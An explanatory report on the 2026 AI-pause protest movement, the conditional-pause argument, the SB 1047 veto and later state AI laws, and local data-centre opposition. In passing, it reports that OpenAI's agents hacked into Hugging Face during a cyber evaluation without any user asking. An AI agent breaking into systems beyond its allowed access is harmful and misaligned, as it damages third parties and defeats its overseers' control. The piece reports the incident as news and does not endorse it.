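On 28 February 2026 a few hundred people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

Estimates of the march's turnout vary widely. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 marchers in its press release and called the march the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug's count of 500 over the whole day, which includes people at a meeting afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong, since the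 organisers had every reason to count generously and claimed no more than 500. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking account for The Spectator, puts 100 activists at what was evidently the opening rally.

The marchers had little in common beyond wanting AI to slow down. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and barely mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators brought a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Many people told Transformer's reporter they were worried about the water and electricity that data centres use. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march.

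PauseAI and Pull the Plug put into practice the agreement that Bristow and colleagues had found between people who fear extinction and people who object to present harms. Lurken said there were "good points on both sides" and that nobody had to choose between them. Members of such a coalition can agree on slowing AI development while disagreeing about why, but the coalition may struggle if a government offers to fix only one of the problems. For example, artists might stop protesting if a good copyright law passed, even though it would do nothing about extinction.

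In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the marcher sayyesdono complained of "a lot of AI hype" from the speakers, whose "Doomer" talk made AI sound more transformative than the marcher thought it was. Luccioni and LaCroix had made the same objection to protest in general.

Extinction Rebellion's influence went beyond Lurken. The group has long asked governments to tell the truth, act now and let citizens' assemblies decide, and its volunteer saw all three demands in the London march. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and decide, and the London march ended with a small unofficial one. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) also sees Extinction Rebellion's approach in Stop AI. Climate campaigners brought experience of blocking roads and training volunteers, which AI researchers mostly lacked,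 but their involvement also made it easier for critics to treat the protests as another cause taken up by the same activists.

One claim in PauseAI's press release went beyond its evidence. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said there was "scientific consensus" that the systems companies hope to build could have catastrophic consequences, and added that this was "not hyperbole". Field's survey gives him some support if "could" means only that the possibility deserves attention, although many of the respondents also thought the risks overstated. The survey doesn't show a consensus about how likely a catastrophe is, and the release also quotes Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10% to 50%.

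### San Francisco and the rest of 2026

Trazzi said that nearly 200 people joined Stop the AI Race on 21 March 2026 for a march from Anthropic's office to those of OpenAI and xAI, but Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens". On 11 July the group marched again, with a marching band, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express (2026) put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of more than 200. The writer Robin Sloan, who took part, estimated "the low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026).

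OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that month. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The news drew more volunteers than any march had. After the break-in, weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100, and they reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a Guardian report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

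Pull the Plug, which had grown to about 300 members, began disrupting events. In the autumn, three members got into a dinner at a London hotel where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Two unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out, while the third filmed it for Instagram. One of the three, a 28-year-old bartender, had never taken direct action before. A woman who climbed on a chair at an AI conference and called the people in charge of the technology incompetent got 153,000 likes on Instagram, several hundred times the number of people at the February march.

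Crowds in the United States did not grow steadily. About two dozen people rallied outside the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco on its last day in September (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). About the same number stood outside OpenAI's office on 20 October, as part of a walkout organised by the new group Irreplaceable in 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had founded Irreplaceable in August to press for federal laws. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI, by Agence France-Presse's count, published in Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), although Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in some 20 cities worldwide.

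The rallies in September and October fell on working days and the marches on Saturdays, which explains some of the difference. Still, fewer people came in November than in July, despite four months of alarming news in between. Because a march takes most of a Saturday and signing up online takes only a minute, a surge in sign-ups may not increase turnout.

PauseAI UK says its protests have doubled in size roughly every seven months. If 300 people marched in February and the trend held, about 730 should have marched in November, nine months later (300 × 2^(9/7)). Yeni Şafak, which carried interviews by the Turkish agency Anadolu, reported "hundreds" at the group's November march in London, which is consistent with the trend but also with no growth. One marcher, a 33-year-old called Chris, said he knew his fear of superintelligence sounded "very crazy and very science fiction" before explaining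 why he held it.

### Four demands

PauseAI wants governments to stop AI development until someone can show that more powerful systems are safe, while Stop AI wants them to ban superintelligence permanently. Kaufmyn argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of such a system before building it. If she is right, PauseAI's condition could never be met and its pause would also be permanent. So the two groups differ mainly over whether proof of safety is possible.

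Pull the Plug asks for a citizens' assembly without specifying what it should decide. The assembly could hear all the evidence and vote for faster AI development. Someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could hardly accept that result, but someone who mainly objects that nobody asked the public might. Transformer points out that climate and economic campaigners have asked for such assemblies for years and rarely made much progress with them.

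Stop the AI Race began with the smallest demand, which is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a conditional pause. Each company would stop training more capable models if every other major developer credibly did the same. Existing models could stay in use, and researchers would move to safety work and narrower applications. Sloan wrote that he wouldn't have joined a march with the message "AI BAD", but that this demand impressed him because company heads could conceivably meet it.

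### How a conditional pause is supposed to work

AI companies tend to answer calls to stop by saying that their rivals would race ahead. A company that stopped alone would lose income and influence, and somebody else would build the dangerous system anyway. If that is right, even an executive who thinks AI could kill everyone has a reason to carry on.

The conditional pause takes this excuse at its word. Suppose there are only two companies, and each scores the possible outcomes like this:

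- 3 if both pause
- 2 if it races while the other pauses
- 1 if both race
- 0 if it pauses while the other races

A company does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0) and by pausing if its rival pauses (3 instead of 2). Both companies can therefore get stuck in a race that neither wants, because neither can be sure that the other would stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A company loses nothing during the race by promising to pause if its rival does, because it can keep racing until then. The promise also gives the rival a reason to stop. An executive who means what he says about his rivals should be glad to make this promise. If he refuses, his rivals were probably not his only reason for racing.

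The argument depends on the second score. A company that expects to make a fortune by being the only one still racing might give that outcome a 4. It then does better by racing no matter what its rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. This company could make the same promise without giving anything up and break it as soon as it could do so unnoticed. Nobody can therefore tell the two kinds of company apart by listening to their heads.

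Even sincere promises might not produce a pause, because if every company has promised to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep their word and continue training indefinitely. Someone has to set a date for them all to stop together.

A single holdout also releases all the others. If ten developers each had an 80% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all ten joined would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. In practice, a company is more likely to join when its rivals have, and Trazzi is counting on this.

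Someone would then have to check that companies had paused. Inspectors could look for large training runs, which need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It would be harder to see whether a company was improving a finished model with cleverer methods, or what its researchers were working on. Companies would also have to agree on which models count as more capable. If inspectors can't verify a pause, an honest company has the same reason to fear its rivals as before.

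China makes all of this harder, because the demand covers every major laboratory in the world, including the Chinese ones. Neither Chinese nor American company heads can make a credible promise to stop if their government wants them to continue. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the November rally, told Agence France-Presse that OpenAI would get ahead if only Anthropic slowed down, and China would if only the United States did. By then Stop the AI Race was asking Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group whose leaders wrote the bestseller "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", had proposed a draft in May, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A treaty could provide the inspectors and penalties that a promise lacks,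 but it is a much larger demand than the one that had attracted Sloan.

Hassabis came closest to saying yes. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a pause that everyone joined, and he answered, "I think so." PauseAI fairly presents this as support in principle, but a brief answer in an interview is not the public commitment that Trazzi had asked for. Anthropic's research institute gave more detail in a post that Sloan quotes, saying it would help to build the means of verifying a pause. Once these existed, it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. This is nearly what the marchers outside Anthropic's office wanted, but "we expect" is weaker than a promise, and the verification systems do not exist yet. Financial Express reported in July that the companies had not responded to the group directly.

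### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place because of Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI. One of the group's leaders said Kirchner had punched him in an argument about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. Its members feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

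In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, setting an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who they say also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters that morning. IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) cites court filings alleging that he was carrying a document opposing AI and a list of executives. He faces state and federal charges including attempted murder and arson. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a court appearance on 8 July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing. Two days after the fire, somebody fired a shot at the same house from a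 passing car. Police arrested two people, and nobody has confirmed a connection to the fire.

The suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's home had written online about his fear that AI would cause human extinction. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, and had no other role in the group. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports these details and PauseAI's statement that violence against anyone "is antithetical to everything we stand for". Stop AI also condemned the attack.

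Critics of the movement used the attack to argue against its message. One told Fortune for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Altman, referring to a recent article about himself, wrote on his blog that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In the same post, though, he called fear and anxiety about AI justified and did not dismiss the warnings.

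The critic's claim is plausible, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone can persuade himself that stopping them by force is self-defence. But this applies to any warning of mass death, true or false, so it is a reason to word the warning carefully, not evidence that the danger is small. PauseAI drew the opposite lesson from the attack, arguing that people with such fears are more dangerous when they act alone, with no peaceful movement to join. One case cannot show which effect is larger, and this suspect had contact with a peaceful group for two years.

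Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Fortune's readers not to conflate groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want a pause or regulation. The distinction also matters for how companies protect themselves. In September, the trade publication Cybernews published *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). AI companies have good reason to look out for threats, but a company that tracks activism in general will mostly be watching people who have threatened nobody.

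### Does protest cost AI safety its credibility?

AI safety researchers were arguing about protest before most of these marches took place. In *Alistair's shortform*, an online discussion of whether to blockade OpenAI's offices, one commenter worried that a blockade would make the public think of Terminators and killer robots. Work on AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, would then "look crazy". Researchers had spent years persuading colleagues and officials to take them seriously, and a few protesters blockading an office could undo some of that.

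The commenter also invoked the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action that would affect all of them, the most optimistic person effectively decides whether it happens. If a blockade would do harm and each of twenty activists has a 10% chance of misjudging it as a good idea, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The remedy is to consult others first and give weight to the majority's view. But the majority can also be too timid, and people who always defer to it will protest only once protest is already popular.

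Supporters of protest answer that many people near power already worry about AI but feel they can't say so without losing standing, and that each news story about a march makes speaking up a little easier. They also say that politicians ask lobbyists where the protests are if the problem is so serious. Tegmark had defended the pause letter in a similar way.

Some of the embarrassment comes from the marches themselves. One person at a protest outside OpenAI in March 2024 thought the best speaker by far was a woman condemning violence against Palestinians, because she was the only one who knew how to address a crowd. Others who went to a march thought it felt like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. Evans began his account in The Spectator with "Automation is about to take over the world, apparently", and did not need to discuss whether that could happen.

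Secret funding from people in the AI industry also leaves the protest movement open to the charge of a hidden motive. An anonymous donor who works in the industry supports Pull the Plug, and the Guardian reports that technology insiders fund several of the campaigns. The sums can be modest, though. PauseAI UK runs on about £100,000 a year, and in 2026 it was appealing for donations to stay open.

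There is little sign so far that the protests have driven away respectable allies. Russell spoke at a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026 and later testified for a woman who had helped to chain a door shut. More than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter of August 2025, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by not giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK claims part of the credit and may be right, although Google might have given the institute access anyway.

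None of this is a good test of the effect of blockades, because a politician can sign PauseAI's letter without defending Stop AI's use of them. Experiments with other movements have found that extreme tactics reduce public support, including support for the cause itself. If that holds for AI, Stop AI's tactics could reduce support for PauseAI among people who don't know the two groups differ.

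## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the laws that followed

In August 2024, when PauseAI's protests were still tiny, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring the companies that build the most powerful AI models to guard against catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener had published an outline of it in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. He wasn't asking anyone to pause AI development, but opponents still told him he was legislating against a film plot. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Several of its duties have since become law in California and elsewhere, so we can see which objections lasted.

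### What the bill required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million in computing power to train. GPT-4 took about a fifth of that many calculations, according to outside estimates. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote that no publicly released model had reached the 10^26 threshold. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that trained such a model further, if the extra training was large enough and cost more than $10 million.

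State officials could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but they could have adjusted the cost threshold only for inflation. As computing got cheaper, the bill would therefore have stopped covering new models that were as capable as earlier covered ones. If prices halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the company would have no duties under the bill for that model.

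The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "critical harm" as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
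- other harms of comparable severity

Harm from information that ordinary people could easily find elsewhere did not count.

The vetoed bill would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that included tests for critical harm. It would have barred them from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable such harm. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and they could not have punished employees who reported dangers. Cloud computing companies would have had to identify customers renting enough capacity to train such a model. For the most serious violations, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training,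 and 30% for a repeat.

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. In August, after criticism from the industry, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed a penalty for perjury. He also lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 30 to 9 the next day.

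### Science fiction, prison and the threat to leave

The most direct attack on the idea of the danger came from a technology industry group, in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Its policy director, Todd O'Boyle, said the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world". The comparison poorly describes the first two critical harms, in which people use a model to make a weapon or attack a power grid. It better fits the third, in which a model commits crimes by itself, but the bill's drafters did not claim that this would happen. They wanted developers to test whether it could, and a sceptic could use the same test to show that it couldn't.

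In 2024 there was little evidence of models doing serious damage on their own initiative. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without any user asking them to, which is the first kind of safety incident on the bill's list. The damage was far below $500 million, so the incident doesn't confirm the worst case.

Opponents' most alarming claim about the bill's text was that developers could go to jail. Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, organised a letter saying this could happen "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, made a more careful claim in *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha*, that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator could mean jail for perjury.

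The second claim had some basis, because the bill contained a perjury penalty at the time. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so failing to foresee misuse would not have qualified. The version that reached Newsom had no perjury clause and only civil penalties. Y Combinator's claim was false from the start, and Andreessen Horowitz's was out of date by the final votes.

The complaint about open models, which anyone can download and alter, had more merit. Y Combinator feared that the shutdown duty would amount to a ban on them, but in the final text that duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled. However, the bill also required developers to test what people could do with a model after changing it, including by removing its safeguards. A company can prevent such changes if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the model. The bill would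 therefore have made releasing the largest open models riskier, though it did not ban them.

Wiener made the bill sound milder than it was. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected safety and a catastrophe followed. Under the final text, the attorney general could also act against an imminent threat to public safety or seek a court order to stop a violation.

The remaining arguments were about competition. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead". Y Combinator argued that innovators would have a reason to leave California because companies elsewhere would escape the rules. But the bill's definition of a developer does not mention location, and Wiener pointed out that a company would have to stop doing business in California to avoid the bill. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect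 that they did not believe there would be an exodus, and one called the idea "complete nonsense".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) argues instead that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Those efforts were mainly voluntary commitments and an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, five months after the letter.

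SB 1047 also tested the charge of regulatory capture, and most of the largest companies did not appear to expect to gain from the bill. LeCun had made that charge against Altman in 2023, but OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, as did Meta. Amodei wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", and Musk supported it.

### What Newsom objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

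His main objections were to the bill's text. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions. The second complaint is partly mistaken, because the duties fell on whoever trained the model. A hotel that used the model to answer booking questions would have had none.

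TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's objection that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. A badly targeted rule can do both, but extending the bill to smaller models would have applied it to the start-ups that opponents said they were protecting.

Newsom accepted a milder version of the charge of exaggeration. He wanted any rule to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. That is reasonable to ask of a legislature, but much of the evidence belongs to the companies, and SB 1047 would have made them collect and publish some of it.

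Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his public message. He mentioned in passing that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but did not say how much their opposition, or that of Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, had influenced his decision.

### Three polls and three questions

Both sides claimed public support. A July poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 59% of Californians supported the bill and 20% opposed it (AIPI, 2024). An August poll of 1,005 likely voters found 28% in favour and 46% against. Both polls had margins of error of a few points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

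*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the August questions in full. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats. The question contained no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety. Few small start-ups would have been covered by the bill, because few spend $100 million training a model or $10 million adapting one. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

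AIPI's July question gave both sides, but the supporters' case included biological weapons, while the opponents' case was mostly about innovation and red tape. For its September poll, AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This is the best of the three results because a critic had approved the wording. But support was not very firm, since 48% agreed with the supporters and 33% with the opponents after hearing which public figures were on each side and why.

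The July poll also incidentally tested the charge of exaggeration. Respondents read that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", and most still supported the bill.

### Which duties came back

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help design workable rules. One was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that he tailored it to win Newsom's support. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

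SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) also lists a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a frontier model using the same threshold of 10^26 calculations as SB 1047. Newsom had given that kind of threshold as his main reason for vetoing SB 1047, but he accepted it in SB 53, where the duties attached to it were lighter. This suggests the weight of the duties had mattered more to him than he said.

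| Duty in SB 1047 | What became of it | Time from the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | SB 53 | 12 months |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | SB 53, usually within 15 days; New York's RAISE Act, within 72 hours | 12 months; nearly 15 months |
| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 | 12 months |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Compulsory in Illinois's SB 315, as passed by the legislature; voluntary in California's SB 813 | 20 months; 23 months |
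| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | In none of these laws | – |
| Be able to shut a model down | In none of these laws | – |
| Check who rents large amounts of computing power | In none of these laws | – |

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to be closer to SB 53. The amendments removed a ban, which legislators had originally passed, on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law takes effect in January 2027.

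An early version of SB 53 required audits, but legislators removed the requirement. The Illinois legislature put an audit requirement into SB 315 in May 2026. Anthropic supported the bill, and so did OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. These details come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), which adds that Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the Illinois bill.

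California still doesn't require audits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will approve organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the SB 813 framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The framework takes effect in January 2027, a year after SB 1047's compulsory audits would have begun. State officials have until January 2028 to decide what an approved organisation must be able to do.

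### The campaign to stop state laws

While states were writing these laws, technology companies and their allies in Washington tried to have Congress forbid them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the clause said companies could not compete with China while obeying fifty sets of rules. Republican governors and child-safety campaigners objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

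Most of these objectors wanted to keep state laws on things like children's safety and faked images and voices, and weren't thinking about extinction. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59% of voters opposed the clause. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online and opposed the clause itself, but the Senate's vote against it was even more lopsided than the poll.

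The charge of exaggeration became more prominent after Newsom signed SB 53. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser who had dismissed "doomer narratives", accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state bills. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states. He exempted child safety laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and a California committee still listed SB 53 as existing law in July 2026.

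By then Congress was considering a proposal closer to SB 1047 than to a ban on state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year.

Companies also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Some of the advertisements against him attacked his former job at Palantir and the software company's work for the immigration authorities. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. Election spending by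 opponents of regulation can delay a law without persuading voters that the danger is exaggerated, because the advertisements don't have to mention the danger.

### A delay without the charge of exaggeration

The European Union postponed part of its AI law in 2026, though hardly anyone argued that the dangers were not real. Most of the 2024 law's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, saying that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a postponement, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.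 The duties now start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The first of these delays is 16 months, longer than the one-year delay that Newsom's veto caused in California. So arguments about burden and readiness are enough to produce a delay of this size. The EU also left in place its duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which address catastrophic risks and had applied since August 2025. If disbelief in catastrophe were the main cause of delay, one would expect lawmakers to postpone those duties.

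California's trouble with audits looks similar. Legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. Four trade groups that opposed another bill with audits described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent", without agreed standards or enough resources. Someone can make that argument and still fully accept that a chatbot may encourage a teenager to kill himself.

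The open letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023, and SB 53 took effect 33 months later. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its first duties would have applied from January 2025, 12 months before SB 53. The claim that the warnings were exaggerated can therefore explain at most 12 of the 33 months, and probably much less, since large majorities of legislators voted against the people making that claim and Newsom rejected it in writing.

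The dismissal of warnings as exaggeration may have had more influence on which duties returned in later laws. People who think a danger is remote will accept cheap precautions but refuse expensive ones, and California passed the cheap ones. But a company that takes the danger seriously and wants to protect its profits would do the same, so the motive can't be inferred from this pattern. In June 2026 Amodei, who had been unsure about SB 1047 two years earlier, wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models. None of the state laws passed since the veto grants that power.

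## Local opposition to data centres

Far more Americans have acted against data centres than have marched against AI. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a plan to rezone 838 acres for data centres petitioned for a referendum in March 2026. Election officials accepted 21,029 of their signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. That is about 40 times the organisers' highest figure for the London march a month earlier. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, but that can't fully explain such a large gap.

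People who live near a data centre site can picture the noise, and they get an electricity bill every month. Usually a council, county board or referendum can reject the project. AI companies need large sites, so they have been moving into rural areas. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes how conservative ranchers and farmers there have joined left-leaning environmental groups. In New Mexico, both are worried about the water for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building in a drought-stricken part of the state.

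Residents also avoid the coordination problem that makes a conditional pause so difficult. A town that refuses a data centre keeps its quiet and its water even if the developer builds in the next state. The refusal gains nothing for someone who fears extinction, because the same model will be trained elsewhere.

### What residents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, has tried to count the projects that local opposition held up. By the spring of 2025 it had found $18 billion worth of blocked projects and another $46 billion worth of delayed ones. However, a delayed project may still go ahead, and opposition may be only one of several reasons for the delay. A few giant projects can also dominate a total based on announced costs, since Project Jupiter alone is priced at more than twice the $64 billion total.

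Despite local opposition, US data centre capacity under construction rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

Opponents in some communities got everything they wanted. In Monterey Park, California, the developer HMC StratCap withdrew its proposal in March 2026, and voters banned data centres in June anyway. One campaigner told Governing that a ban passed by voters would bind future councils even if developers paid to get friendly candidates elected. Opponents in two Missouri cities never got a vote. A judge in Independence ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives, and campaigners in Joplin collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.

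Texas was the most prominent state to act. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on grid approvals in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026) calls this a "statewide moratorium", which is too strong because the pause affects only projects that still need approval. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott in November, dismissed his promises to rein in developers as "nothing more than an election year stunt" and said she would halt approvals until the legislature had acted. Even her plan would allow a good deal of construction to continue. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, quotes an analyst who expects projects that already have power and permits to continue, and those with power but no state environmental permit to be delayed by 12 to 18 months. He thinks projects with neither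 will probably go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere".

### The votes of 3 November 2026

On the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, which comes out as follows when sorted by type and state:

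| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Banned some, usually large ones | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Set other binding conditions, such as voter approval | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Stated their opposition, without legal effect | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a step that would have helped a project | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
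| Refused to state their support, without legal effect | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rejected a new review requirement (the one exception) | 1 | North Dakota |

All of these votes were local, though some reports made them sound much bigger. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is wrong, because no state voted as a whole and localities in only five of the ten adopted any kind of ban. An article republished by TPM lists "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio" among the results, but the ban passed in three Ohio communities, not statewide. Campaigners sought a statewide ban on centres using more than 25 megawatts, but their proposal, which needed 413,487 valid signatures by July, did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

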